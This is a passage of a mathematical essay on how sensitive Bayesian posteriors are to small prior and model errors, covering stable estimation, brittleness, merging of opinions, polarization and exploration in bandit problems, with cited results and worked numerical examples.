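Statisticians often estimate a quantity that can take any value in a range. The prior is then a density, a curve whose height gives the probability per unit of length, and precise data can make most of that curve irrelevant. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, in their 1963 paper *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*, called this stable estimation. It needs a region B of values for which three things hold:

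- the total likelihood outside B is at most a small fraction α of the total inside;
- the prior density is nearly flat inside B, always between some height φ and (1 + β)φ;
- the prior density outside B is never more than κ times φ.

Evidence can bring agents with very different priors close together if it concentrates the likelihood in a region B where both priors are nearly flat. If the integral of the likelihood outside B is at most α times its integral inside, and the prior density outside B is at most κ times its smallest value inside, then the posterior probability outside B is at most κα. If the prior density also varies by at most a factor of 1 + β within B, the posterior there has the same shape as the likelihood to within that factor. With α = 0.0001, β = 0.05 and κ = 100, at most 1 per cent of the posterior lies outside B, and the total variation distance (TV) between the posterior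 and the one from a flat prior is at most about 0.022. Two agents whose priors meet these conditions therefore have posteriors less than 0.05 apart in TV after seeing the same evidence, even if one prior favours low values by 100 to 1, the other favours high values by as much, and the priors are 0.98 apart.

The conditions also explain why a rough prior can be good enough. After seeing the data, an agent needs to know only that its prior density is nearly flat in the region the data favor and not vastly higher elsewhere.

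A prior that puts a lump of probability on one exact value breaks the third condition, because the density there is infinite. Edwards and colleagues also examine this case, in which a sharp hypothesis competes with a diffuse one. Suppose an instrument's error is either exactly 0 or equally likely to be anywhere in a range 100 standard errors wide, and a measurement puts it two standard errors from 0. A conventional significance test rejects 0 at the 5 per cent level. But for a Bayesian, the measurement favours 0 by 5.4 to 1, because the diffuse hypothesis spreads its probability so thinly. For an agent whose range is twice as wide, the ratio is 10.8 to 1. The two agents' ratios still differ by a factor of 2 however many measurements they take, even though their estimates of the error, supposing it is not 0, become practically identical.

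### Why sensitivity can grow with more data

Gustafson and Wasserman measured sensitivity in a way that seems to contradict all this. Gustafson and Wasserman (1995), in *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference*, shift a tiny share of the prior toward an alternative prior and divide the resulting change in the posterior by the change in the prior, both in TV. When the alternative can be any prior at all, the largest possible ratio is

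(highest likelihood of the data under any hypothesis) / (probability of the data under the mixture)

If an agent gives the whistling fault no weight, a whistle makes this ratio 1/0.0001, or 10,000. Gustafson and Wasserman show that in ordinary statistical models with k unknown parameters, the ratio grows as n^(k/2), where n is the number of observations, so the posterior appears to become more sensitive to the prior as data accumulate.

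One of their examples has n readings that scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1, and a bell-curve prior for the mean, centred on 0 with the same standard deviation. If the average reading is m, the ratio is

√(n + 1) · exp[n · m² / (2(n + 1))]

If the readings average 0.5, they can multiply the odds of an alternative prior against the original by at most 11 after 100 readings and 113 after 10,000. The alternative that reaches this limit puts all its probability at exactly 0.5. If an agent moved 0.001 of its prior to that point, the point's posterior weight would be 0.011 after 100 readings, 0.10 after 10,000 and 0.53 after a million, provided the average stayed at 0.5.

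Few agents would have a reason to put the lump there before seeing the readings, and one that did would rarely see the average land on it. After 10,000 readings the average has a standard error of 0.01, and under the bell-curve prior it falls within 0.01 of the lump only about 0.7 per cent of the time. As n grows, the ratio rises in proportion to √n, but the chance that the average falls within one standard error of the lump shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. These effects cancel, so the average change in the posterior stays near 0.001, within the limit that the de-conditioning lemma sets.

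Gustafson and Wasserman show that banning lumps does not stop the growth. One can instead raise the prior density by, say, 10 per cent in a tiny interval around the best estimate. For a very narrow interval, the ratio is then nearly the posterior probability of the interval divided by its prior probability, which grows as the posterior becomes more sharply peaked. But both changes are small, and the posterior's can never become large. To see why, take the density-ratio distance between two priors, which is the largest gap between the two agents' log-odds for any pair of hypotheses:

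d(w, w′) = max over ν, μ of { ln[w(ν)/w(μ)] − ln[w′(ν)/w′(μ)] }

The odds form of Bayes' theorem applies to every pair of hypotheses, so evidence leaves this distance unchanged unless it rules out a hypothesis in the pair that sets it, in which case the distance can shrink but never grow. Smith and Rigat (2011), in *Isoseparation and robustness in parametric Bayesian inference*, call this property isoseparation and trace it to a 1978 thesis by Lorraine DeRobertis. Because the distance never grows, the posteriors are never more than tanh(d/4) apart in TV, as with two hypotheses. Raising the prior density by 10 per cent in any region makes d equal to ln 1.1, which keeps the posteriors within 0.024 of each other. Gustafson and Wasserman's ratio grows without limit only because the change in the prior shrinks toward zero faster than the change in the posterior.

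Two bell curves with slightly different centres are infinitely far apart in density-ratio distance, because the ratio of their heights grows without limit in the tails. Smith and Rigat therefore measure the distance only over the region where the posterior concentrates. Bell curves with standard deviation 1 and centres at 0 and 1 are 0.38 apart in TV, but over any interval of length 0.1 the log of their ratio varies by only 0.1. Once the data confine the quantity to such an interval, the posteriors are at most 0.025 apart in TV, even if the shared likelihood is wrong. Smith and Rigat conclude that the TV distance between priors has "virtually no bearing" on the TV distance between posteriors.

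Gustafson and Wasserman get a sensible measure of sensitivity by restricting the alternative priors. If the only alternatives to a bell-curve prior are bell curves of the same width, sensitivity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It is then roughly the standard error divided by the prior's width, times a factor that grows with the conflict between prior and data. In *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, Gustafson finds that the result depends heavily on how one measures the size of the change in the prior, and that models with more parameters require a narrower set of alternatives to keep the measure well behaved.

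### Brittle posteriors

The most alarming results concern changes to what the hypotheses predict. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) begins with a case in which small errors do little harm. A bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the others are fair. Someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in ten flips, so the probability that it is the trick coin is 0.91. If the ordinary coins in fact land heads only 49 per cent of the time, the correct probability is 0.93. A person who thinks that there are 100 coins and that the ordinary ones are fair still gets 0.91. The errors matter little here because each flip has only two possible outcomes.

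When data are measured on a continuous scale, collecting more of them need not reduce the effect of a small change to the model. Owhadi and colleagues start with a family of distributions and a prior over them, and allow each distribution to be replaced with any other within a distance α, in total variation or a looser metric. They assume that no distribution in the family gives a single point positive probability, so the probability of any one reading shrinks toward zero as the instrument becomes more precise. However small α is and however many data there are, if the data are precise enough, someone who knows them can choose replacements that move the posterior estimate of a quantity to practically any value in its range. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference under finite information in a continuous world*, prove a similar result for models that match the true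 distribution exactly on any finite number of its features.

When two agents disagree about what each hypothesis predicts, the same evidence adds different amounts to their log-odds. Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, give an example of how much this can matter. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the centre of a bump-shaped distribution, and the prior for θ is flat. The data are 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, and the posterior mean of θ is 0.26. A critic then changes every distribution with θ below 0.99 by cutting a very narrow notch, where the density is zero, at each of the four data points. These distributions hardly change in total variation distance, but they now give the data a probability of zero. This rules out every θ below 0.99, so the posterior mean jumps above 0.99, even though with such a θ the chance of four readings of 0.40 or less is about 10⁻³⁸.

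The more precise the instrument, the smaller the change in a hypothesis needed to rule out one reading. If a hypothesis spreads its probability evenly over a million possible readings, removing one of them changes its distribution by a millionth in total variation distance, and observing that reading would then refute it. With 100 possible readings, a change of 0.001 can lower the probability of one reading only from 0.010 to 0.009, and observing that reading then moves the log-odds by only 0.1.

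Wallstrom and Higdon object that the critic needs the data to know where to put the notches, so nobody could write down such a model beforehand or would believe it afterwards. The proof of the de-conditioning lemma supports them, because it uses the agents' shared predictions only in its last step. Without that step, it still shows that the average change in the posterior is at most twice the TV distance between the two agents' joint distributions of hypotheses and data. If a critic fixes the notches in advance and changes each distribution by a millionth, four readings change the posterior by at most eight millionths on average, under the original model's probabilities. This bound grows with the number of readings, as small errors in the likelihood accumulate, and is useless after a million.

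In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, an update for a statistics blog, Owhadi and Scovel accept that the worst priors depend on the data and "look nasty", but argue that these priors are directions in which Bayesian updating is unstable, and that the number of such directions grows as data accumulate. They compare the problem to a computer simulation of a physical system, where a badly chosen time step makes the result diverge. Engineers can recognize a bad time step on sight, but they still need a rule that separates safe steps from unsafe ones, and Bayesian inference on continuous data has no such rule yet. Forcing every model to give the data nearly the same probability would restore stability, but the likelihood ratios would then all be close to 1 and the agent would learn almost nothing.

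Owhadi and Scovel also studied a version in which the critic cannot see the data. The critic can still remove the small amount of prior probability around the true value, after which no amount of data leads the agent to it. In a comment on the update, the statistician Christian Hennig asked why anyone would want a prior that gives zero probability to the values around a serious candidate. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that putting some probability around every value makes a prior robust, and that putting more there makes it more robust, if the range of possible values is closed and bounded and the model contains the truth. They added that this fails when the range is unbounded because, for any given ε, some neighbourhood has probability less than ε.

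An agent with infinitely many hypotheses has the same problem. However small ε is, all but finitely many of its hypotheses have weights below ε, so a change of ε in TV can reduce any one of these to zero. If that hypothesis is true and predicts differently from the rest, the changed agent never comes to believe it, while the original agent may learn it from the same data.

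## Merging of opinions and its limits

If two agents give different but nonzero weights to the same list of hypotheses and keep seeing the same evidence, each is certain that their predictions will converge, however far apart they began. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem that doesn't require the agents to share a list of hypotheses. Edwards, Lindman and Savage gave this kind of convergence as one reason people call empirical research objective. But a very small difference between two agents' priors can violate the theorem's conditions.

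### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

Let P and Q be two agents' probability distributions over an infinite sequence of observations x₁, x₂, …. Let d(n) be the total variation distance between their predictions after n observations.

These predictions cover the whole future, including such events as a gauge showing red infinitely often. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that P calls impossible is impossible under Q too. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture in an online economics course, states the theorem as follows. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then

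Q(d(n) → 0) = 1

If P is also absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then P gives merging a probability of one as well.

The proof follows the ratio of the probabilities that the two agents gave to the evidence so far:

Z(n) = Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ)

By P's reckoning, the average value of this ratio after the next observation equals its present value, which makes it a martingale. A martingale that is never negative settles down to a limit, Z, with probability one. Absolute continuity ensures that Q's probability for any event is P's average of Z over that event. Q therefore gives probability zero to the event that Z is 0. The distance can then be written as

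d(n) = E_P[|Z − Z(n)| given x₁…xₙ] / (2 · Z(n))

The numerator is the expected error, under P, of Z(n) as an estimate of Z, and it shrinks to zero as the evidence comes in. The denominator approaches 2Z, which is positive with Q-probability one, so the distance goes to zero.

When agents share a list of hypotheses, the ratio settles at Z, which is the weight one agent first gave the true hypothesis divided by the weight the other gave it. Before testing the machine, the warier agent put the chance of a fault at 0.011 and the doubtful agent put it at 0.5. If the machine is sound, the ratio approaches 0.989/0.5, or 1.98. If it is faulty, the ratio drops to 0.011/0.5, or 0.022, at the first failed test.

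As two agents' opinions merge, the limit on the regret from copying each other, 2R · TV, shrinks with the distance between them, but they may still act differently. QuantEcon's main example has two agents forecasting the flips of a coin. After k heads in n flips, the sceptic gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 9) and the optimist gives it (k + 8)/(n + 9), so they start at 1/9 and 8/9. If they bet on each flip, they bet on opposite sides whenever the number of heads is within 3.5 of half the flips. With a fair coin, this never stops happening. After 10,000 flips, the chance that they bet on opposite sides is still about 5.6 per cent, although on a bet that pays 1, neither agent would then expect to lose more than 0.0013 by copying the other.

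### Agreement about the near future

The theorem compares forecasts of the entire future. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a less demanding standard because they wanted to know when players in infinitely long games settle into an equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) distinguish strong merging, Blackwell and Dubins's kind, from weak merging, in which forecasts need to converge only over any fixed number of future steps.

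Two agents' opinions can merge weakly without merging strongly. Suppose one agent expects every reading of an instrument to scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while another expects the reading at step m to scatter around 2/√m with the same standard deviation. After 100 readings, their forecasts of the next one are 0.08 apart in total variation distance, and this distance keeps shrinking. But the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 1 at every step, because 2/√m approaches 0 so slowly that one could tell for certain from an endless run of readings which agent was right. If the second agent instead expects the reading at step m to scatter around 2/m, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.08 after 100 readings and falls to zero.

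Most learners' forecasts differ from the true probabilities in the same way. If a coin lands heads 65 per cent of the time and an agent has a smooth prior over its bias, the agent's forecast of the next flip approaches 0.65. Its forecast of the whole future stays at a distance of 1 from the true one, because it gives probability zero to the share of heads settling at exactly 65 per cent. The distance would go to zero only if the prior gave positive probability to a bias of exactly 0.65.

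Weak merging is enough to bring two agents' policy values together if the agents discount the future and cannot influence what they see. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, and the weights sum to 1, the agents' values for any policy differ by at most 0.01 plus the distance between their forecasts of the next 500 observations.

### A finite budget of disagreement

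Dominance, a stronger condition than absolute continuity, limits the total amount of disagreement. P dominates Q if P gives every event at least c times the probability that Q gives it, for some fixed positive c. A Bayesian agent's mixture dominates each of its hypotheses, with c equal to that hypothesis's weight. Solomonoff's prior, for example, dominates every computable hypothesis.

The proof measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's probability divided by P's. Let KL(t) be the divergence between the two agents' predictions of observation t, given everything before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the expected divergences of the separate steps add up to the divergence over the whole sequence:

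E_Q[KL(1) + … + KL(n)] = E_Q[ln(Q(x₁…xₙ) / P(x₁…xₙ))] ≤ ln(1/c)

The last step holds because dominance keeps the ratio inside the logarithm from ever exceeding 1/c. Pinsker's inequality then says that KL(t) is at least twice the square of the TV distance between the predictions. A step on which they differ by more than δ therefore uses up more than 2δ² of the budget, and the expected number of such steps is at most

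ln(1/c) / (2δ²)

If the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2^(−10), then on average its predictions differ from the true probabilities by more than 0.1 on at most about 347 steps. Each further halving of the weight raises this limit by at most 35 steps.

The budget also limits how often two agents with different priors can disagree. If their predictions on some step lie at distances a and b from the true probabilities and more than δ from each other, then a + b exceeds δ, and the two agents together use up at least 2a² + 2b², which is more than δ². Two agents who both give the truth a weight of 2^(−10) therefore differ by more than 0.1 on at most about 1,390 steps, on average.

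### How long agreement can take

The budget limits the number of disagreements but not when they happen. Suppose that a gauge has always shown green. One agent is certain that from reading N onward it will show red or green at random. The other gives this a probability of one half, and gives the other half to green forever. Here c is one half, so the budget allows at most 35 steps with a difference above 0.1. But the distance between the agents' forecasts of the whole future stays at 0.5 until reading N, and N can be ten or ten billion. So no single rate of merging holds for all pairs of agents, even pairs with the same c. The delay matters most to an agent that must make an irreversible choice around reading N.

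Merging can be slow in ordinary problems too. QuantEcon drew 80 coins from the sceptic's prior and had both agents watch the flips. The average distance between their forecasts of the whole future was 0.49 after 500 flips and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4 per cent of the time, which the optimist had considered extremely improbable. In the long run the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

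The distance also doesn't have to fall at every step. In one of QuantEcon's examples with five possible outcomes, the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.200 to 0.233, even when the expectation uses the probabilities of the agent that is certain to merge. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* gives a sharper example with a single claim. Two agents give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to a hidden fact. Both expect a coin to be fair and give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the coin and the fact will "match", meaning heads if the fact is true and tails if it is false. If the coin lands heads, their probabilities for the claim become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. Both agents update correctly on the same flip, and either result takes them from agreeing about the claim to a gap of 0.8.

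### Certainty by the agent's own lights

The theorem shows that merging has probability one according to Q, but Q may be wrong. Suppose a narrow agent is certain that a coin's probability of heads is below 0.5 and thinks all values in that range equally likely, while a broad agent thinks all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The narrow agent's probabilities are never more than twice the broad agent's, so the narrow agent is certain that their opinions will merge. It expects their forecasts of the next flip to differ by more than 0.1 on at most 35 flips. If the coin actually lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the broad agent's forecast goes to 0.9 while the narrow agent's goes to 0.5, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future goes to 1.

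Philosophers have raised this objection against convergence theorems in general. Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that such theorems show only that a Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth, not that it will. John Earman later complained that the phrase "almost surely" is sometimes used to hide unpleasant facts. Gordon Belot went further in 2013 and argued that the theorems count against Bayesianism, because they imply that a Bayesian agent cannot have reasonable doubts about its eventual success.

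Adam Elga replied that this certainty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who rejects the rule can doubt that its own beliefs will converge. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues defended a different standard, on which a sound method must let investigators settle their disagreements through shared evidence. Nielsen and Stewart ask which priors this covers, how much evidence it takes, and whether agreement is sure or only almost sure. These replies may answer the charge that Bayesians are arrogant, but they don't help someone who suspects that their prior has left out the truth, because the theorem rules out that failure only by the probabilities in that same prior.

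### Consensus or polarization

The broad agent, unlike the narrow one, gives probability one half to the coin landing heads more than half the time, and so to a permanent disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart prove that this pattern is general. Any P splits into two parts, one absolutely continuous with respect to Q and one that gives probability one to an event that has probability zero under Q. Let δ now be the first part's share of P. Then P gives probability δ to merging with Q and 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1, so it gives probability zero to the distance settling at, say, 0.6 or swinging back and forth forever.

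The law holds if Q gives positive probability to every finite body of evidence that P does, and if the evidence eventually settles every question the agents have probabilities for. In the proof, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem covers the first part of P. The second part gives probability 1 to some event that has probability 0 under Q, and no evidence can change a probability of 0 or 1. The law also shows that merging with probability one requires absolute continuity.

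An agent might copy another's prior but drop one hypothesis that had a weight of 0.001. If no finite evidence could prove that hypothesis, and its long-run predictions have probability zero under all the others, then the original agent assigns probability 0.999 to the two agents' opinions merging and 0.001 to their becoming completely polarized.

Polarization in this sense may matter little in practice. If one agent is certain that a coin lands heads 50 per cent of the time and another is certain that it does so 50.1 per cent of the time, their predictions differ by a distance of 1 over the whole future, but only 0.001 on the next flip. Dropping a hypothesis does serious damage when that hypothesis makes very different predictions about the near future.

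Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, since it is unclear whose probabilities an agent's own should be continuous with. When the possibilities form a continuum, every prior gives probability zero to some of them. An agent with a countable list of hypotheses can give each one positive probability, so that its prior dominates them all, but this doesn't guarantee that the prior dominates the truth if the truth is not on the list.

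### Questions that the evidence leaves open

Merging requires both agents to see the same observations. If one agent sees every flip of a fair coin and another sees only the heads, without knowing that the tails are left out, the second agent's forecast of heads approaches 1. Agents who act differently may also gather different evidence. Even when agents share evidence, their opinions may not merge if that evidence is uncertain, like a glimpse of a gauge in poor light. Huttegger (2015), in *Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics*, extends the theorem to one kind of uncertain evidence but finds that merging does not hold for uncertain evidence in general.

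The theorem also does not cover events that the agents never observe. Two agents who watch the gauge of an idle machine may agree completely about the gauge and still disagree about what would happen if someone started the machine. In a similar case from economics, a monopolist who never changes its price learns how much it sells at that price, but not how much it would sell at another.

Disagreement can also persist when agents are unsure how their signals depend on the truth, as Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in 2016. Very little doubt is needed. For example, two agents might both start with a probability of 0.5 that a machine is faulty. One is certain that its gauge shows red on 30 per cent of readings if the machine is sound and 70 per cent if it is faulty. The other expects 29 and 71 per cent, but allows a probability of 0.001 that the gauge is unreliable,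 in which case every share of red from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, whether or not the machine is faulty.

Suppose that the machine is sound and the share of red stays at 30 per cent. The first agent becomes certain that there is no fault and starts the machine. The second agent at first agrees, and after 2,000 readings its probability of a fault is below 0.0001. But because the share is 30 per cent and not 29, this agent concludes as readings accumulate that the gauge is unreliable and that its readings are no evidence about the fault. Its probability of a fault rises back above the threshold of 0.01 after about 30,000 readings and returns to 0.5 by 100,000. The agents then agree about every future reading, but the first would start the machine and the second would expect to lose 49 by doing so.

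Shrinking the second agent's doubt about the gauge from 0.001 to a billionth only delays this result, but changing what the agent expects an unreliable gauge to show can prevent it. If the agent expected a share of red near 29 or 71 per cent, with a bell curve of standard deviation 5 percentage points around each, a share of 30 per cent would still favour a sound machine by more than 10¹⁴ to 1.

### Small errors and rival explanations

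When two explanations predict the same data, a small error in an agent's model can also decide which one it comes to believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker who tries to explain poor results by her ability q and her circumstances c, each a number between 0 and 1. Two explanations fit equally well. In one, she has no ability (q = 0), so her circumstances don't matter. In the other, her ability and circumstances both equal a certain value d and cancel out exactly.

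The data cannot separate these explanations, so the posterior favours the one surrounded by more parameter values that fit almost as well. After t observations, the values near q = 0 that still fit form a strip whose width shrinks as t^(−1/2). In one version of Jin's example, the values near the point q = c = d form a patch that shrinks only as t^(−5/12), because the fit worsens very slowly away from that point. Since the patch shrinks more slowly than the strip, the worker comes to blame her circumstances.

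Now suppose the true average of one of her signals is slightly above 0, but her model allows only averages of 0 or below. The same two explanations still fit best, and equally well. But a small mismatch between ability and circumstances now worsens the fit much more, so the patch shrinks as t^(−2/3) and the worker comes to blame her ability.

| True average of the signal | Rate for no ability | Rate for circumstances | What she ends up believing |
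|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | t^(−1/2) | t^(−5/12) | Circumstances |
| Anything above 0 | t^(−1/2) | t^(−2/3) | No ability |

The switch happens no matter how small the error τ in the average is, but the beliefs involved change slowly. With no error, a million times as much data raises the odds in favour of circumstances only about threefold. By the same calculation, an error of τ starts to matter only after roughly 1/τ² observations, which is a million for an error of 0.001. Jin compares this with a 2020 result by Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii about people who learn by watching one another. An arbitrarily small misperception of what others are like can make them all certain of something false.

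In Jin's theorem, the prior does not affect which explanation the worker settles on, provided that it is smooth and positive everywhere. But if she put a probability of one in a million on exactly q = c = d, then, unlike the strip, this point mass would not shrink as the data accumulated. She would end up blaming her circumstances whatever the value of τ, even though her prior had changed by only a millionth in total variation distance.

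## When the agent's actions decide what it learns

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem assumes that both agents see the same observations. When agents' actions affect what they observe, a small difference between their priors can make them act differently and so see different observations. The theorem still applies if both agents follow the same policy, but their predictions about the results of actions that the policy never takes need not merge.

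### An option that only one agent tries

At every step, an agent chooses between two options. The known option always pays 0.5. The unknown option either pays 1 every time or pays 0 every time, and the agent gives probability p to its being good. Each step counts γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before. A single trial settles the matter, so an agent that tries the unknown option stays with it if it pays 1 and goes back if it pays 0. The two plans are worth

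never try: 0.5/(1 − γ) = 5

try now: p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p) · 0.5γ/(1 − γ) = 10p + 4.5(1 − p)

Trying is better when p is above the threshold

(1 − γ)/(2 − γ) = 1/11 ≈ 0.0909

An agent below the threshold never tries the unknown option. The known option gives no evidence about the unknown one, so the agent's belief doesn't change and it keeps making the same choice. Any Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future, including AIXI, can get stuck this way.

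Two agents with p = 0.090 and p = 0.092 differ by 0.024 in log-odds, about an eighth of the gap between the bolder and the warier agent. The agent at 0.090 expects 4.995 from trying the option and never tries it, while the agent at 0.092 expects 5.006 and tries it at once. If the option is good, the first agent earns 5 and the second earns 10.

The agent at 0.090 always takes the known option and correctly predicts a payment of 0.5 at every step, so it never sees evidence that would change its probability. The agent at 0.092 would make the same forecasts if it kept to the known option, but it tries the unknown one, and a single trial makes it certain about that option. The gap between their log-odds stays constant only while they share evidence.

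Thompson sampling instead tries the unknown option with probability p at each step until it has tried it once, which takes about 11 steps on average for both agents. The table gives each agent's expected total discounted reward in the two cases.

| Agent | Weight on good | Reward if good | Reward if bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.090 | 5 | 5 |
| Bayes-optimal | 0.092 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.090 | 7.49 | 4.75 |
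| Thompson sampling | 0.092 | 7.52 | 4.75 |

A more patient agent will try the option at a lower p, because the odds at the threshold always equal 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.0099, but an agent that never tries a good option then loses 50 in discounted reward instead of 5. If the agent instead counts H steps equally and ignores everything after them, the threshold is 1/(H + 1), so any positive p is enough once H is large enough. Simchowitz and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the "grain of truth" argument, in which a Bayesian algorithm with a very long horizon needs only a tiny weight on the truth. The argument does not apply to an agent with a fixed discount factor below 1, because its threshold stays above zero however long it lives.

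### Giving up on the better option

In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild modelled a store that does not know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. He showed that a store that maximizes its expected discounted profit eventually settles on one price, and that with positive probability it is the less profitable one. Two stores with the same prior can end up charging different prices forever because their early customers happened to behave differently.

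The same thing happens in the two-option problem if the unknown option's payments are random. Suppose that at each step it pays 1 with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.4 if it is bad, and otherwise fails to pay. Each payment multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 2/3. For an agent on the border of giving up, the best plan is to continue until failures outnumber payments by one. With γ = 0.9, this plan gains 0.51 on average if the option is good and loses 0.27 if it is bad. The agent should therefore give up when its odds fall below 0.521, the ratio of the loss to the gain before rounding.

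An agent that starts at p = 0.5 has odds of 1, so it gives up once failures outnumber payments by two, at odds of 4/9. A result from Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, gives the chance that it does so when the option is good. They prove that one divided by the posterior weight of the true hypothesis is a martingale, so its expected value after the next observation equals its present value. The reason is that observation x multiplies the odds of a rival μ against the truth ν by μ(x)/ν(x). If ν is true, the average of this factor is

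Σ ν(x) · μ(x)/ν(x) = Σ μ(x) = 1

This holds for every action, so it holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it uses only what it has seen. The odds against the truth equal the inverse weight minus one, so they are also a martingale. For this agent they start at 1 and end either at 9/4, where it gives up on the better option, or near 0, where it is convinced of the truth. Their average must stay at 1, so the agent gives up with probability 4/9, or 44 per cent.

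A small change in the prior can considerably change the agent's chance of abandoning a good option. An agent that starts with a prior of 0.539 gives up when failures outnumber successes by two, and its chance of abandoning a good option is 44 per cent. An agent that starts with a prior of 0.541 continues until failures outnumber successes by three, which lowers the chance to 30 per cent.

After giving up, the agent that started at 0.5 believes forever that the option is good with probability 0.31. This belief is calibrated, since 31 per cent of all agents with the same prior who give up have abandoned a good option. In 1988, David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer studied the general problem of an agent that controls a random process whose parameters it doesn't know. They proved that the agent's beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not necessarily to the truth, and that in some problems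 the optimal policy leaves learning incomplete.

### What a planner can lose

A Bayes-optimal agent with a slightly wrong prior may miss out on a good option forever, yet its expected loss is small if we calculate it under the right prior. Let w be the right prior and w′ the one the agent acts on, and let each step's reward lie in an interval of length B. Over H steps the range R in the bound 2R · TV becomes HB, so the agent's regret under w is at most

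2HB · TV(w, w′)

Learning does not weaken this bound, which treats a whole policy, including its response to everything the agent might observe, as a single act. It therefore doesn't matter whether agents with the two priors would see the same data. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces H. For the agents at 0.090 and 0.092, the bound is 0.04, and the agent at 0.092 would lose 0.006 under its own prior by copying the other. Not trying the option loses 5 in the good case, but the planner's prior gives that case a probability of only 0.09, and trying it loses 0.5 in every other case.

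Kara and Yüksel prove the same bound for a controller that runs forever, discounts its costs and sees a hidden state only through a noisy sensor. Their prior is over the world's initial state. A hypothesis can be treated as a part of the state that never changes, so their theorem covers an agent unsure which hypothesis is true.

The bound depends on closeness in TV, and Kara and Yüksel show that weak closeness, which ignores small shifts of probability along a line, is not enough in general. In their example, the truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the agent's loss is the square of the error in its guess. Half the time the sensor reports the exact number, and otherwise it reports a random one, without indicating which it has done. The agent's wrong prior cuts the interval into many narrow stripes and puts all the probability on every other stripe. When a reading falls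 in an empty stripe, the agent dismisses it as noise and guesses near the middle of the interval. As the stripes get narrower, the wrong prior converges weakly to the right one, but the TV distance between them stays at 0.5. The agent's expected loss approaches 0.074, while the best possible is 0.0625. A sensor whose readings change gradually with the truth removes the problem, because the agent can no longer tell the stripes apart.

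Errors in the agent's model of how the world responds to actions are more dangerous than errors in its prior. Kara and Yüksel (2024) report in their review, *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, that policies need not be robust to errors in the model of the dynamics, even if the model's predictions converge to the true ones in total variation for every state and action. This is because the agent's choice of action can move along with the error. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1, and its nth model wrongly predicts a large prize at exactly 1/n. For any fixed number the model is right once n is large enough, but the agent always picks 1/n, the one number where the model is wrong. Policies are robust if the predictions also converge when the action shifts slightly from one model to the next.

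The review also gives a condition under which differences between priors disappear whatever the agent does. Take the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and let δ(T) be the smallest overlap between them, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions. Let δ(Q) be the smallest overlap between the sensor's readings in two states. If two agents see the same readings, the expected TV distance between their beliefs about the current state after each step is at most the distance before it multiplied by

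(1 − δ(T)) · (2 − δ(Q))

The expected distance therefore shrinks toward zero if this factor is below 1. The expectation uses one agent's probabilities, and the other agent must not rule out anything the first thinks possible. If the quality of an untried option is redrawn with probability 0.6 at every step, the factor is at most 0.8, and after ten steps the expected distance is at most 0.11. In the two-option problem the quality never changes, so δ(T) is 0 and the factor is not below 1.

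### What Thompson sampling can lose

Simchowitz and colleagues' limit for Thompson sampling, 2H² · TV · B, has an extra factor of H, and their proof shows where it comes from. It covers any rule with a property they call n-Monte Carlo. A rule has this property if, after any history, the distance between the action probabilities it produces from two priors is at most n times the distance between the two posteriors:

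TV(actions) ≤ n · TV(posteriors)

Thompson sampling has n = 1. A rule that draws k hypotheses and takes the action with the highest payoff in any of them has n = k.

The proof compares two runs of the rule in the same world, one with the right prior w and one with a wrong prior w′. The two runs can part only at a round where they choose different actions, so the distance between their complete histories is at most the sum, over the H rounds, of the expected distance between their action probabilities. The n-Monte Carlo property replaces each of these distances with n times the distance between the posteriors. The posterior after a given history doesn't depend on which rule produced that history, so the de-conditioning lemma applies in every round and limits the expected distance between posteriors to 2 · TV(w, w′). Adding up the rounds gives

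TV(histories) ≤ 2nH · TV(w, w′)

Once the histories differ, the agent can lose up to B in each of the H rounds. Multiplying the chance that they differ, at most 2nH · TV, by HB gives the limit 2nH² · TV · B, which is 2H² · TV · B for Thompson sampling. With Thompson sampling, a TV of 0.002 and 100 rounds, the two runs have at most a 40 per cent chance of differing, and the proof counts a loss of B in all 100 rounds if they do. The argument is not specific to choices among fixed options, and Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to problems where actions change a hidden state.

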